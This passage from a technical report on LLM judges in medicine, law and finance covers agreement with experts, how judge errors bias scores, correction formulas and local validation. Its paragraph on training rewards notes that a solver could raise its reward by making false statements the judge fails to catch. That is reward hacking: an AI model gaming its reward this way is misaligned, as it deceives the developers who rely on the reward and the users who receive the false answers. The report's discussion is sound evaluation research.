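Many questions in these fields have no single right answer, so researchers compare judges' verdicts with those of experts. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. For 25 questions in each field, the experts and GPT-4 separately chose the better of two model-written responses.

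| Field | GPT-4 and experts | GPT-4 told to act as an expert | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietetics | 64% | 68% | 75% |
| Mental health | 60% | 64% | 72% |

Guessing would give 50%. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert added 4 percentage points in each field, which is one question out of 25. The written explanations are more informative than this small gain. One psychologist called a response harmful because it suggested a likely diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked harmful or inaccurate advice of this kind and tended to favour the more detailed response. The study shows that a large general-purpose model can miss errors that matter to a specialist, but it doesn't show how a small judge would do.

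More recent judges come closer to experts, though not on every task. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) collected 9,217 physician scores for answers to clinical cases. They gave eight models the published marking criteria and measured how often each model's scores agreed with the physicians'.

| Task | Physicians with one another | Best commercial judge |
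|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic cases from a medical journal | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Written clinical reasoning | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Emergency-department cases | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Diagnostic cases marked out of 19 | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Treatment decisions | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

No judge matched the physicians on all five tasks. On the cases marked out of 19, GPT-5 and Claude agreed with the physicians only 28–30% of the time. The judgments of the five open models, four of which have 8 to 12 billion parameters, were generally further from the physicians' judgments than the commercial models' were.

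Buckley and colleagues then trained Qwen3-32B on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task. The resulting judge, PrecepTron, is too large to count as small in this report, but it runs on a single 80 GB graphics card, so a hospital can use it without sending patient data elsewhere. Training raised its agreement with physicians by 4 to 15 percentage points. On the journal cases, agreement rose from 82% to 92%, matching the agreement between physicians. On the cases marked out of 19, it rose from 46% to 61% after training on 93 scored answers to two cases. Putting five scored examples in the prompt was less reliable than training, and on written clinical reasoning it lowered agreement from 76% to 67%.

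Two cases can't teach a model much medicine, so the training more likely taught it how this group of physicians awards marks. If so, the same method could correct an 8-billion-parameter judge that is too strict or too lenient, but it would not supply facts the judge lacks. The judge would also learn any leniency in the physicians' marking.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) compared nine judges with ten physicians on 3,800 sets of answers. The strong judges could approach the level of agreement between physicians, but judges rarely declined to give a verdict, so they can't be relied on to flag gaps in their knowledge.

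A judge can agree closely with human annotators when it has specific points to check. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini agreed with trained annotators on 95% of 3,864 such points. But if most of the points were satisfied, a judge that approved everything would also have agreed with the annotators most of the time.

Experts can disagree widely. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), two clinicians marked the same 100 answers to questions about patient records. One accepted 26% of them and the other 13%, while the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 14%. The judge would look too strict if compared only with the first clinician, but accurate if compared only with the second. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), which covers 49 studies, found that on complex reasoning tasks models agreed with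 physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another. Where physicians often disagree, this is weaker evidence that the models judge well.

The best evidence on small judges in finance is the experiment by Krumdick and colleagues described earlier, in which Qwen2.5-7B needed a human-written reference to judge questions it could not answer.

### Step judges trained for a subject

Training a small judge on solutions from a field can improve its judgments in that field. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter process reward model on solutions to MMLU-Pro questions in many subjects, using step labels from a larger model. To test it, they had a solver answer each question several times and gave more weight to the answers that the judge scored highly. On law questions, this improved accuracy by 7.9% over an ordinary majority vote, compared with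 1.3% for a judge trained only on mathematics.

The mathematics judge's small gain suggests that skill at checking calculations doesn't transfer well to law. Training on legal questions could help by teaching the judge some law or by teaching it what legal reasoning looks like, and the result doesn't show which. The training and test questions came from the same collection, so the gain from legal training may be smaller on real legal work.

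Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) addressed the lack of knowledge more directly in *Med-PRM*. Their judge, also with 8 billion parameters, reads passages retrieved from clinical guidelines and medical literature before it scores each step. Using it to choose among solutions improved the accuracy of various solvers by up to 13.5%. With a medical solver of the same size, it reached over 80% accuracy on MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams. The researchers describe this as a first for models of this size. These figures measure final answers, so they don't show how often the judge found the false step.

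### Judges that read the evidence

A judge that is given a relevant document can check a step against the text instead of relying on what it learned in training. For example, a judge whose training data never mentioned Tazocin could still reject step 2 if it were given a guideline that lists Tazocin among the drugs that contain penicillin.

Very small models can accurately judge whether a document supports a claim. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) used GPT-4 to create realistic examples of factual errors, then trained small models for this task. Its best model, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy on a collection of such tasks at about one four-hundredth of the cost. The decision-only judge in *JEV-as-a-Judge* similarly came close to GPT-6 when it had the evidence, but it fell behind on questions of expert knowledge.

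This approach works only if the search finds the right passage and the judge correctly determines how it applies. A guideline might list piperacillin–tazobactam without the brand name Tazocin, so the judge would still need to recognize them as the same drug. Legal questions can be harder still, because a passage may state a rule correctly while an exception appears in another document.

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs on an Android phone and searches 63,650 passages from 87 guideline documents. Its 300-million-parameter search model found relevant passages nearly as well as cloud-based systems did, but on average the passages did not improve the answers of the 4-billion-parameter model that read them. Writing answers is harder than checking a single claim, but a small judge might also struggle to apply a passage to the case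 it is judging.

### How a judge's errors distort scores

When researchers use a judge to mark a test, its errors change the score. As set out in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the relationship is

measured accuracy = true accuracy × TPR + (1 − true accuracy) × (1 − TNR)

The first term covers correct answers the judge accepts, and the second covers wrong answers it accepts. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and rejects only 30% of wrong ones. A system that is right 60% of the time scores 85%, and one that is right 70% of the time scores 87.5%. Both scores are too high, and the true difference of 10 points shrinks to 2.5. More generally, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by TPR + TNR − 1, which is 0.25 here.

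Judges inflate scores by similar amounts on medical tests. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a test of medical questions in Bangla, a judge gave GPT-5-mini 80.2% while human assessors gave it 65.7%. The judge gave all eight models it marked higher scores than people did. *BanTMedQA* suggests that judges reward fluent and confident writing even when the clinical content is incomplete or wrong. On 600 responses, the rank correlation between the judge's scores and the physicians' was 0.53. Such a judge may be good enough to separate a strong system from a weak one, but its scores are a poor measure of how often either is right.

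Overall agreement with experts can hide this problem. Before using a judge to mark the Zanzibar assistant's answers, Ren compared candidate judges with physicians on 6,853 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. None of the candidates was small, but the same check works for a judge of any size.

| Judge | Agreement when the criterion was not met | Agreement when it was met | Overall agreement |
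|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82% | 70% | 72% |
| GPT-5 mini | 70% | 81% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 68% | 84% | 82% |
| Nemotron-253B | 55% | 93% | 87% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 45% | 96% | 89% |
| Always answers "met" | 0% | 100% | 85% |

GPT-5 had the lowest overall agreement of the five models but was best at noticing unmet criteria. Ren chose gpt-oss-120b, partly because the share of criteria it marked as met was only 3.8 percentage points below the physicians' share. Ren treats this slight strictness as a known bias in every score the judge produces.

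The formula suggests that the same judge can underrate a strong system and overrate a weak one. With a TPR of 84% and a TNR of 68%, the judge scores a system too low if it meets more than about 67% of the criteria and too high if it meets fewer. A system that met 40% of them would score 53%.

### Correcting the score

If TPR and TNR are known, researchers can rearrange the formula to recover the true accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978 and is known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

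true accuracy = (measured accuracy + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

For the system that scored 85% above, this gives (0.85 + 0.30 − 1) / 0.25, or 60%.

The correction fails if the judge's error rates differ between the systems that researchers want to compare. In the example from Zhou and colleagues given earlier, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of a weaker solver's wrong solutions but only 17% of a stronger one's. If both solvers were right 60% of the time and the judge accepted 95% of the correct solutions from each, the weaker solver would score 70% and the stronger one 90%. Researchers who had measured TNR only on the weaker solver would correct its score to 60%, but they would raise the stronger solver's score to 92%, slightly further from the true 60%.

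*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls the assumption of constant error rates judge invariance, and describes an alternative that doesn't need it. Experts label a sample of answers from the system under test, and the estimate becomes

accuracy = expert score on the sample + λ × (judge's score on all answers − judge's score on the sample)

The estimate starts from the experts' labels, and the judge's verdicts only adjust it for how the sample differs from the full set. If experts accept 60% of the sample, and the judge accepts 85% of the sample and 87% of all answers, the estimate is 60% plus 2λ percentage points. Researchers choose the weight λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so λ is close to 0 when the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the experts' labels. However, every new system needs its own expert labels.

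Even when the error rates are constant, a weak judge or a shortage of labels can make the correction fail. As TPR + TNR − 1 approaches zero, small errors in the measured rates become large errors in the result. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of product recommendations, had only three labelled examples of one class in one dataset, and three of the four corrected scores for that dataset were below zero. The correction also fails when the judge flags no defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which a judge reported no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23.

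### Grading, training and screening

When a judge grades a benchmark, a reference answer is the best protection against gaps in its knowledge, because it can compare answers without knowing the subject. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) uses Qwen3-4B this way to mark answers to questions about medical images. The researchers cared most about avoiding false acceptances, which inflate a system's score, whereas rejecting a correct answer in unusual wording only makes the score more conservative. Without references, a lenient judge is unreliable for ranking systems of similar ability, particularly if one system's errors are more plausible.

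If a judge gives a training reward of 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to those it rejects, the average reward is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones by TPR + TNR − 1. With a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 30%, correct answers receive 0.95 on average and wrong ones 0.70. A solver could raise its reward by making false statements that the judge misses. Training also changes the kinds of mistake the solver makes, so a TNR measured beforehand may no longer apply. Developers can reduce these risks by using questions with known answers or giving the judge documents to check claims against, and by having experts check samples during training.

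In screening, the judge decides which answers reach a user, so the key measure is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If a solver is right 70% of the time, a judge with a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 30% accepts 66.5 correct answers and 21 wrong ones out of every 100. About 24% of the accepted answers are then wrong, compared with 30% with no judge. Raising TNR to 80% would cut this to 8%. Some errors are also far more dangerous than others, so a low error rate is not enough if the remaining errors include the advice about Tazocin. Passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge helps only if the small judge's confidence drops when it lacks a fact. Checking every high-stakes claim against a trusted source is safer, whatever the judge's confidence.

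### Validating a judge on local expert labels

Published results can't show how a judge will perform on a particular hospital's records or a particular firm's contracts, because its error rates depend on the questions and on the solver. An organisation can measure them as follows:

1. Take a random sample of real questions and have the solver that will be used in practice answer them.
2. Have at least two experts mark each answer independently, without seeing the judge's verdict, and bring in another expert to settle disagreements. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form displayed the verdict, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have pulled the human labels towards it.
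3. Have the experts record whether each error is a false fact, a faulty inference or an omission. If the judge mostly misses false facts, giving it documents is more likely to help than letting it reason for longer.
4. Use part of the sample to choose the prompt and any confidence threshold, and the rest to measure TPR and TNR.
5. Run the judge more than once on the same answers. In *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering*, repeated scores for one set of questions had a reliability of only 0.69, where 1 means perfectly repeatable.
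6. Compare the judge's agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with one another, and repeat the test whenever the solver, the judge or the type of question changes.

If wrong answers are rare, a random sample may contain too few of them to measure TNR. The organisation can add answers that are likely to be wrong, such as those on which several judges disagree. It then has to give these answers less weight in the calculation, because they are more common in the sample than in normal use.

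The number of labels needed depends on how good the judge is. If experts have labelled n wrong answers, uncertainty about TNR alone gives the corrected accuracy a standard error of about

(1 − true accuracy) / (TPR + TNR − 1) × √[TNR × (1 − TNR) / n]

The table applies this to a system that is right 60% of the time and a judge with a TPR of 95%. It shows the 95% margin of error in percentage points.

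| Judge's TNR | 20 wrong answers labelled | 200 wrong answers labelled |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | ±32 | ±10 |
| 80% | ±9 | ±3 |

Experts would have to label about 500 of this system's answers to find 200 wrong ones. Even with that many labels, an estimate that relies on a weak judge would have a margin of error of 10 points. The experts' labels alone would give a margin of about 4 points.
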